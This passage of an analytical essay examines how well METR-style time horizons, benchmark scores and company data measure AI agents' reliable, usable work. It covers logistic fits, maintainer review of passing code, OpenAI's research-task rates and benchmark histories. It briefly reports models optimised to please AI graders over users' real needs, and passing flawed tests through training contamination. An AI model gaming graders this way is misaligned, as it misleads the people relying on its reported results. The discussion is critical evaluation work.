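A task as long as the horizon *h* has a 50% chance of success, one twice as long has 25%, and one three times as long has 12.5%. The same formula gives the horizon at any other reliability level. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times *h*, and the 99% horizon is about one sixty-ninth of *h*.

Ord's model does not fit METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5. On its original set of tasks, METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Starting from 289 minutes, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure, and a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

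METR's logistic curve can fit both figures because its slope is adjustable. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon of 289 minutes and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is 3.42 halvings shorter. The slope is therefore ln(4)/3.42, or about 0.41 per halving. At that slope, reaching 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, takes 11.3 halvings from 289 minutes, which puts the 99% horizon at about 7 seconds.

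Ord's model has no slope to adjust, so the 50% horizon fixes the whole curve. In the data, success falls more gradually with task length, with the agent failing more short tasks and passing more long ones than the model predicts. Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that the rate fell as the task went on for every AI model. Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

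Differences between tasks could produce this pattern even if Ord were right about each kind of task. Suppose the agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on one kind of task, which makes up 40% of the set, and 18 hours on the kind that makes up the rest. Suppose also that Ord's formula holds exactly within each kind. The agent would then pass about 50% of 289-minute tasks and 80% of 27-minute tasks overall, matching METR's estimates for Opus 4.5. This invented mixture gives a 99% horizon of about one minute.

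| Curve for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant failure rate | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Mixture of two kinds of task | 289 minutes | 28 minutes | 12 minutes | 1 minute |
| METR's logistic curve | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull curve | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

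The last three curves agree almost exactly at 50% and 80%, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 25. We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead.

Comparison with an older model is another reason to distrust the 7 seconds. In 2025 Epoch AI extended the logistic curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had horizons of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, and got a 99% horizon of a little over half a minute. Epoch AI called this a naive extrapolation. Opus 4.5 had longer horizons than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at both 50% and 80%, but its extrapolated 99% horizon is only about a fifth as long. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse at very short tasks, so the curve probably doesn't hold that far from the data.

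In the mixture, the agent's 99% horizon is about 16 minutes on the kind of task that suits it and 26 seconds on the other kind. An employer who could tell the two kinds apart would do much better than the overall figure suggests, because they could immediately give the agent 15-minute jobs of the first kind.

### Is a 50% bar too low?

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, many people took the result as a sign that AI had become too capable for the test. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance." He accepted that the 80% chart has the same general shape at a much lower level, but pointed out that there are no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

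Marcus is right that the tasks can still distinguish models when the required success rate is higher. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly one and a half to three hours, depending on the slope, and METR has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. But he goes too far in saying that the 50% graph doesn't address reliability at all, because a 50% horizon is one point on a curve that also covers shorter tasks. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 should pass about 92% of 15-minute tasks. The graph becomes uninformative at the success rates needed for unattended work, where the curves in the table diverge.

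METR says it doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and reliable human times for them are harder to obtain. The sample would have to be large because failures are rare at that level. To be 95% confident that an agent's success rate on some kind of task is at least 99%, a tester would have to see it pass about 300 independent tasks without a failure, which is more than the 228 tasks of all lengths in Time Horizon 1.1.

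Faulty tasks are a harder problem. Suppose 2% of the tasks have a broken grader that rejects every solution. With the slope for Opus 4.5, this would shorten the measured 50% horizon by about 7% and the 80% horizon by about 16%. There would be no measured 99% horizon, because even a perfect agent could score at most 98%.

People don't reach 99% on these tests either. In the original study, the people METR timed succeeded on nearly all of the four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. But that doesn't make 50% the human standard of reliability. Epoch AI notes that many of them failed because they lacked the right expertise, got bored or were interrupted. METR's pay scheme also rewarded quick guesses and giving up early. A professional doing her own job knows more about the task and has more reason to finish it.

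A test of high reliability would probably look quite different from METR's. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced such a test in November 2026, with 544 elementary questions about text and images. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test is meant to show whether a model can answer such questions, and slight variations on them, correctly every time. According to Google, the leading models had made significant progress on them over the previous six months. A test of this size can distinguish a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, but it can't show how long a task such a model could complete reliably.

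### Do the 50% and 80% horizons grow together?

METR expects time horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate in its original study of models from 2019 to 2025. But the two Claude models discussed above, which Anthropic released nine months apart, don't fit this pattern.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
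|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | about 60 minutes | about 15 minutes | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Growth | 4.8-fold | 1.8-fold | |

Between these models, the 50% horizon doubled about every four months and the 80% horizon about every ten and a half months. If that continued, agents would soon complete some very long tasks while remaining unreliable on much shorter ones. But two models are too few to establish a trend, especially when the estimate for Opus 4.5 is so uncertain. The longer series is better evidence, and it suggests that the two horizons grow at the same rate.

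Results from 2026 don't settle the matter. Ramez Naam's comparison of METR's chart with real work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI implies 80% horizons of roughly 5 to 11 hours for recent models. He got those figures by extending the chart's trend, so they can't be used to test it.

On a logistic curve, horizons at all reliability levels grow at the same rate only if the slope stays constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.69, compared with 0.41 for Opus 4.5. A flatter slope matters more at higher reliability. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widened from 2 doublings to 3.4, while the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons widened from 6.6 to 11.3. Any error in the 80% horizon becomes more than three times as large, in doublings, at 99%.

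If the slope does stay constant, the 99% horizon on Ord's model reaches any given task length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.5, it takes about eleven doublings. At one doubling every four months, agents would go from succeeding at a job half the time to succeeding 99% of the time in about two years on Ord's model, or nearly four on the logistic curve.

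## Does passing the test mean the work is usable?

Every success rate in the previous section is the share of attempts that a grader passed. But work can pass every check and still not be good enough to use, like the expense claim that the accountant sent back. A program can check only what its author thought of and could write down as a rule. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR says that automatic scoring also restricts the form a solution can take and reduces the need for value judgements.

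How much this matters depends on what people do with the work after the test. If *P* is the pass rate, *a* is the share of passing work that the customer would accept, and *b* is the share of failing work that she would accept anyway, then

usable share = *P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*.

The share of work that fails the test but is still usable is usually small, but it isn't always zero, because graders sometimes reject good work. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks, and the customer accepts half of the work that passes and 5% of the work that fails. The usable share is (0.60 × 0.50) + (0.40 × 0.05) = 0.32, or 32%.

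If *a*, the share of passing work the customer accepts, stays the same over time, the pass rate misstates the usable share but gives roughly the right trend. When the pass rate doubles from 40% to 80% and the customer still accepts half of what passes, the usable share rises from 23% to 41%. But if she accepts only a quarter of the newer agent's passing work, the usable share falls from 23% to 21%, even though the pass rate has doubled.

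Such a fall could happen if developers train their models to satisfy graders. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is only one writer's impression of one model, so to find out whether *a* is falling, people would need to read the work and say whether they would use it.

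### Would the maintainers accept the code?

In 2025 METR compared automatic and human scoring on 18 programming tasks from large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed the code and judged none of the passing work ready to add to the project's official version. Much of it did what the task asked, but it lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was hard to maintain.

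METR estimated that the passing work needed 20 to 30 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have spent on the whole task. The acceptance rate was zero, but the agent had done about two thirds of the work on the tasks it passed. Across all the tasks, that would save a developer about a quarter of her time, minus the time she spends reading the agent's code and finding out which attempts failed.

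METR followed this in 2026 with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the change didn't do its main job, broke other code, or was too low in quality. Better tests might have caught the first two problems, but quality is harder to test for.

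Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of the agents' passing changes, that would count as 50%, because 34 is half of 68.

The study is limited as evidence about today's agents because it tested agents from between mid-2024 and late 2025 and judged only their first drafts. A human contributor usually revises the code after getting comments from the maintainer, but the agents had no chance to do so. METR did not claim to have found a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities.

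Acceptable work can also cost too much. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six AI models each tried to improve on an advanced entry, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, although many were not very original.

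METR estimated that a 1% improvement costs about $2,500 when people do the work, but called this estimate very uncertain. At that rate, people would charge $3,750 for Opus 4.8's gain. If an agent spent its full $10,000 budget on it, the result would be real and usable but would cost nearly three times as much as the human work.

Other benchmarks avoid the gap between passing and acceptance by using the customer's judgement to grade the work. The Remote Labor Index does this for freelance projects, and its latest reported best score is the 15.8% mentioned earlier. The Berkeley benchmark in the PYMNTS headline uses assignments from working professionals, and agents completed about one in four. Yiyou Sun, one of its core authors, said the team created it to check predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The two percentages come from different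 tasks and graders, so we can't use them to compare kinds of work. But both are much lower than the scores the best models get on many automatically graded tests.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

A company that uses agents every day can also look at what happens to the work its staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

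| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On a threshold reading, agents working without help still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks and almost two thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. On a trend reading, their success rate doubled between March and October on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

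Unlike with a benchmark, OpenAI's researchers chose these tasks themselves. They decided each day what to give an agent and what to do on their own, so the tasks in October differed from those in March. The success rates are estimates, and so are the hours, which describe how long a person would probably have needed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement.

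The rates for different kinds of work show how large that effect could be. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from a Russian technology site, gives two more rates, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

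Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, and the difficult code, where they succeeded 25% of the time. If monitoring made up 10% of the tasks in March and 40% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 30.4% to 46.6%, or about 16 points, even if no agent had improved. Researchers who see agents improving may also start to give them harder jobs, and the overall rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. OpenAI could separate changes in ability from changes in the mix of tasks by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks.

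Work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, so agents need close supervision, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some researchers described part of the output as "AI slop". If the 46% success estimate counts work with such mistakes as successful, the usable share is lower.

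An agent that can't finish a task alone can still be useful. Infobae reports that in an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In another survey, researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

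METR was sceptical of similar answers at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees there estimated in informal votes that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

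The amount of work researchers delegate has a similar weakness. In October the median OpenAI researcher's agent usage was worth about $2,400 a day at list prices. In an earlier report, described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI cautioned that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret, since more lines of code need not mean more research progress.

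### Is real work 33 times harder than the benchmark?

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam's comparison of METR's chart with real work, uses these data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published for its own staff. Together they give 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

For comparison, he estimated the newest models' 80% horizons on METR's scale from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons he was comparing them with. He concluded that charts based on benchmarks badly misrepresent what AI can do in real work.

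The longer figure in this comparison is therefore an extrapolation. The 80% chart in Naam's essay ends with Claude Mythos Preview, at four hours in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Later models are probably stronger, so the true gap may well be larger. But the difference between 15 and 33 depends on a rule of thumb, and an error of five index points would double or halve the result.

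A bigger problem is that METR and the AI companies may be counting different people's time. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need. Its own maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors, and Naam himself cites estimates that insiders could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI and Google estimated how long one of their own researchers would need, we should convert METR's hours into insiders' hours before comparing the two.

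| How much faster insiders work | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| 5 times | 6.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| 10 times | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 18 times | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |

A factor of ten explains most of the gap Naam describes, though Naam is right that it doesn't explain all of it. The rest is about two doublings, or six to eight months of progress at the recent benchmark rate. But if the companies' estimates describe an ordinary programmer instead of an insider, the factor of ten doesn't apply and the whole gap remains.

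Some of OpenAI's tasks may have failed because the researcher's request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke. Naam therefore raised the agents' success rates before calculating the 16-minute figure. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

We can check this roughly by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two October figures, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoint of each range. Without any adjustment, the curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since he used adjusted rates. If one task in ten was impossible, a true success rate of 51% would show up as 46%, and the corrected horizon would be about 26 minutes. If one in five was impossible, it would be about 44 minutes. That could shrink the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold, so Naam's conclusion holds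 under this check.

### Is the gap getting wider?

Naam also claims that real work is falling further behind the benchmark. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the growth of the gap would matter more for forecasts than its size, because each milestone would be delayed by longer than the last instead of by a fixed time.

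OpenAI's published success rates for March and October can support two very different answers. This table shows the horizons we get by fitting a separate curve to each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's while the 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam describes. This happened because success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the October curve is flatter.

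But a small change in the rates would remove the effect. Curves with the same slope in both months still come within about one and a half percentage points of all four published rates. With those curves, the 80% horizon rises from about 7 minutes to 28, doubling every three and a half months, as fast as the benchmark. Whether the gap is widening therefore depends on success rates for tasks of well under an hour. Naam had OpenAI's monthly rates by task length, so his evidence is better than this calculation, but it covers only four months. Google's figures cover a single period, so they can't show a trend.

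On the benchmark trend, the horizon would only about double in four months, and a change in which tasks researchers delegate could easily hide that. For example, if the share of ambiguous or impossible requests had risen from zero to one in ten, a true 80% horizon of 26 minutes would have appeared to fall to 16. OpenAI also changed its method between its September and November reports, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

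Naam's claim has some independent support, at least in its direction. When METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, it warned that its index measures tasks that are easy to verify and so might overstate the real improvement, though the estimate could also be too low if AI automates more of the research. Naam has good evidence that agents do much worse on the work researchers give them than a benchmark horizon suggests, but he still has little evidence that they are improving more slowly on that work.

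### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Even a researcher's daily tasks are mostly pieces of a project that somebody else has planned. To see how agents manage a whole project, a Princeton-led team gave them research questions that human scientists had answered in work not yet published. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's July 2026 account of the study in AI as Normal Technology, calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the original study. The agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online, and the people reviewing the agents' work had spent months on the same questions.

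Researchers with two unpublished AI papers wrote down the main research questions behind them. For each paper, an agent then had six days, and thousands of dollars for AI models and computing, to do the research and write its own paper. The researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and rejected both without hesitation.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. The agents had proposed research directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within the first day, they had given up their most ambitious goals. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

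The agents also had AI tools that reviewed their drafts, and these tools found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of doing better experiments. So for many of the faults, the agents had the criticism in time but didn't act on it well. The study's authors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they became fixed on an early idea and couldn't use feedback.

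A checklist would have given these papers considerable partial credit, since each agent proposed good ideas, ran experiments and wrote up its results. The reviewers judged whether those parts together gave a sound answer. If the threshold is a publishable paper, neither agent met it.

The result is weaker evidence about how far away success is. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. No human newcomer was given the same six days, so we don't know how many people would have passed. The team acknowledges that it is known for doubting explosive AI progress, and says that it recruited collaborators who don't all share its views. Because this was the first such evaluation, there is no earlier result to compare it with. The team plans to repeat the exercise regularly with newer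 models, which would make it possible to see a trend.

### "Borderline above the bar"

In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues that reported a test of judgement with a comparison over time. It included tasks that matter for automating AI research but have no answer a program could check. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

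Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, makes two claims about this test that sound contradictory. It says that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

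The words the press account quotes from METR describe performance relative to a bar, but the account does not say where that bar lies. The two statements would conflict if METR meant "borderline useful", but the bar may instead mark the minimum quality for a design worth considering, with usefulness as a higher standard. A publisher might rate a manuscript just good enough to discuss and still not want to print it. METR's label may also summarise a model's performance as a whole, while the verdict on usefulness applies to each design separately.

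Someone who wants to hand evaluation design over to a model should go by the verdict that no design was useful, because METR's researchers would still have to do the job themselves, and would also have spent time reading the models' attempts. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is relevant to forecasts of the next few years. Models would probably reach this stage before producing useful designs, so the change makes success in the near future more likely than it seemed a year ago.

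It is difficult to say how much more likely, because the labels rank the designs but don't measure the distance between them. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline" might be most of the work needed to reach a useful design, or only the easy part. Two points in time also can't show whether progress is steady.

METR's staff found no useful designs, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many they read. If they read ten, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If they read thirty, the upper limit would be about 10%. Even an occasional useful design could help an expert, who can discard the rest, but only if reading them all takes her less time than designing an evaluation herself.

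METR also tested whether models could score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. The test may have used the same collection of conceptual arguments, already rated by people, that METR (2026) used in September to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release. Researchers can compare any number of new models with existing ratings, so a trend in this kind of judgement is fairly easy to track. But an expert has to judge each new evaluation design, and the expert's standards may shift from year to year. To guard against that, METR could mix last year's designs with this year's and have its staff score them all without knowing which model produced each one.

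The same difficulty may slow the models' progress. Developers reward models for correct results in coding and mathematics, but they can't easily do so when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

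## How often has partial success been followed by full success?

How much a near miss should change a forecast depends partly on what followed earlier near misses, including those that never led to full success. Benchmarks provide the best records of this because many models are scored on the same test and the scores are dated.

### Four benchmark histories

Two of the benchmarks in the table come from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2 the solver works out a rule from a few examples, and in ARC-AGI-3 an agent has to discover the goal of a small game by playing it. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. SWE-bench Verified is the set of real software repairs discussed earlier.

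| Benchmark | First score in the series | Passed 10% | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Last score in the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | close to 0% | during 2025 | December 2025 | by October 2026 | 95.8% (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | by September 2026 | by September 2026 | September 2026, with a different harness | 100% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath | 2% (late 2024) | December 2024 | between January and September 2026 | by September 2026, after corrections to the questions | 94% (September 2026) |
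| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (late 2024) | earlier | earlier | not by the end of 2025 | 80.9% (end of 2025) |

The latest ARC scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The other two rows combine Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* with Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

Some of these dates depend on the harness as much as on the model. The company Poetiq was the first to pass 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in a verified test, on 5 December 2025 according to IntuitionLabs. Its harness, built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54% at $30 per task. ARC Prize (2025) listed the best commercial model without such a harness at 37.6%, at $2.20 per task.

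The harness made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the lower score came from the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

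On the Standard harness, the score rose eightfold, from 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, a thirteenfold rise, but Astra got the higher score with an adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July how much Sol's score depended on its settings. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels once its harness kept its reasoning and condensed older material. The scores of 97% to 100% that ARC Prize lists for later models are close to Astra's adapter score, so it would be risky to read them as a rise from 62.7%.

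### Did a low first score mean a long wait?

Partial success was not followed by full success on these three benchmarks. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to more than half in about six months. On FrontierMath, it rose from 2% to 94% in about 21 months. On SWE-bench Verified, it started at 55% and was still below 90% a year later.

On the logistic curve described earlier, equal progress moves a score much less near 0% than in the middle. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he didn't appreciate this. He says a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, and this is roughly true on the curve. The first rise changes the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.71 and the second by 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% changes it by 0.20.

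Even someone who knew this could have made a bad forecast for FrontierMath. At the end of 2024 the best score was 2%, and within weeks OpenAI announced 24% for its o3 model. A year later the best score was 40.7%. A forecaster who assumed that the log-odds would keep rising at the same rate would have expected 90% in about September 2026 if she measured the rate from the 2% score, but in 2029 if she measured it from the 24% score. The 2026 forecast turned out to be right, though partly by luck, since Epoch AI corrected the questions in the meantime.

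Missing a threshold was an equally poor guide to how long reaching it would take. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved as "No", with the best score more than 40 points short, but the best model passed 85% within nine months.

Full success has also quickly followed closer misses. In 2025 AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but all of them failed the sixth and last problem. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several systems got a perfect score in July 2026. The problems change each year, so the 2026 set may have suited AI systems better, but the perfect scores leave little doubt that the systems had improved.

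### Why the table isn't a base rate

Three of the four benchmarks passed 90% within about two years. This does not show that a partial result has a 75% chance of becoming a full one in that time.

These benchmarks are in the table because they are famous, and a benchmark tends to become famous if models make visible progress on it. Their designers also chose tasks that somebody could already do, whereas an open research problem may not be solvable. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people solved each task the designers kept.

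Developers also work directly on famous benchmarks. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported ARC scores in their model documentation by the end of 2025. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that when Poetiq reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 by adjusting its prompts and code, an observer objected that the method was specific to the puzzles and might not transfer. An office task that nobody is trying to solve may improve more slowly.

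A model can do well on a benchmark and still do poorly even on its successor. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests the month before. If we had only these smaller models' results, AI would seem to have barely started making progress on ARC-AGI-3.

Older benchmarks offer slower cases. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes three that matter here:

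- Image recognition took about five years. In 2010 the best system misclassified 28.2% of the pictures in the ImageNet challenge, and by 2015 the best system did better than a well-practised person, who got 5.1% wrong.
- Speech recognition took 17 years. Researchers introduced a test based on recorded telephone calls in 2000. In 2011 the best systems still had error rates above 15%, against 5–6% for people, and they caught up only in 2016–2017.
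- Resolving ambiguous pronouns took eight years or eleven, depending on what counts. Researchers introduced the Winograd schemas in 2010–2011. Entrants for a cash prize in 2016 barely beat chance.

On the pronoun test, too, what looked like full success turned out to be partial. Systems reached the prize's 90% standard by 2019, but researchers suspected them of exploiting patterns in the questions and built a harder version. The best systems scored 59–74% on it, while people scored 94%. In 2022, a language model reached 96.1% on the harder version.

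Karnofsky chose these three cases to show that AI had overtaken people, so all of them ended in full success. Household robotics hasn't reached that point yet. In a 1994 passage that Karnofsky quotes, the linguist Steven Pinker listed recognising a face, lifting a pencil and walking across a room among the hardest engineering problems. Computers now recognise faces routinely, but 32 years later families still can't rely on a general-purpose robot to do their housework.

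### Counting cases that haven't finished

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for data like these. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long, so they call the observations censored. For near misses, the event being timed is full success instead of death, and an unsolved task is censored at the last date anyone checked it.

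Suppose we have followed eight tasks from their first near miss. Four were completed, after 1, 1, 2 and 5 years. The other four remain unsolved: three after 1.5, 3 and 3 years, and housework after 10. For each completion time, we take the tasks that were unsolved and still under observation just before it, and calculate the share that remained unsolved. Then we multiply these shares together.

| Years since near miss | Tasks still being followed | Tasks completed | Estimated share still unsolved |
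|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The estimated chance of success within two years is 40%. Counting only the completed tasks would give 75%, since three of the four took two years or less. Counting every unfinished task as a failure would give three out of eight, or 38%. The error from counting unfinished tasks as failures grows with time. At five years, that method gives 50%, while the survival estimate is 70%. But the last step of the survival estimate depends on only two tasks, so the 70% is very uncertain.

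This method assumes that tasks people stop tracking have the same prospects as those they keep tracking, which is doubtful for benchmarks. If researchers quietly drop tests on which nobody makes progress, the estimates will be too optimistic. Researchers also replace tests that are nearly solved. After the best score on the original OSWorld rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in a year, researchers released the harder OSWorld 2.0, on which the best agent at first completed about a fifth of the tasks.

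Putting tasks from different periods in one sample can also mix different rates of progress. Speech recognition research in 2000 had far less money and computing power than AI research on mathematics had in 2025. A larger study could estimate separate rates for each period and for physical and digital work, but it would still miss tasks that nobody turned into a benchmark.

### Faulty questions and the last few points

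A benchmark can also look unsolved because some of its questions are flawed. If 10% of the questions have graders that reject every correct answer, a model that solves 90% of the sound questions scores 81%, one that solves 95% scores 85.5%, and one that solves 99% scores 89.1%. From the first model to the last, the failure rate on sound questions falls from 10% to 1%, but the score rises by only about eight points and cannot pass 90%.

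Flawed questions may have limited scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose from 71.7% to 80.9% during 2025, more slowly than forecasters expected. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions were holding scores near 80%, because separate analyses had put the error rate at 5–10%. But in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. These make up 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 84%.

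Models can score above that 84%. Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, which leaves about 65 that none had solved. So at least 17 of the 82 flawed problems must have been solved. A model can pass a flawed test if its code happens to match what the test checks for, or if it has seen the answer, and OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A score well above 84% could therefore be worse evidence of programming ability than a score just below it.

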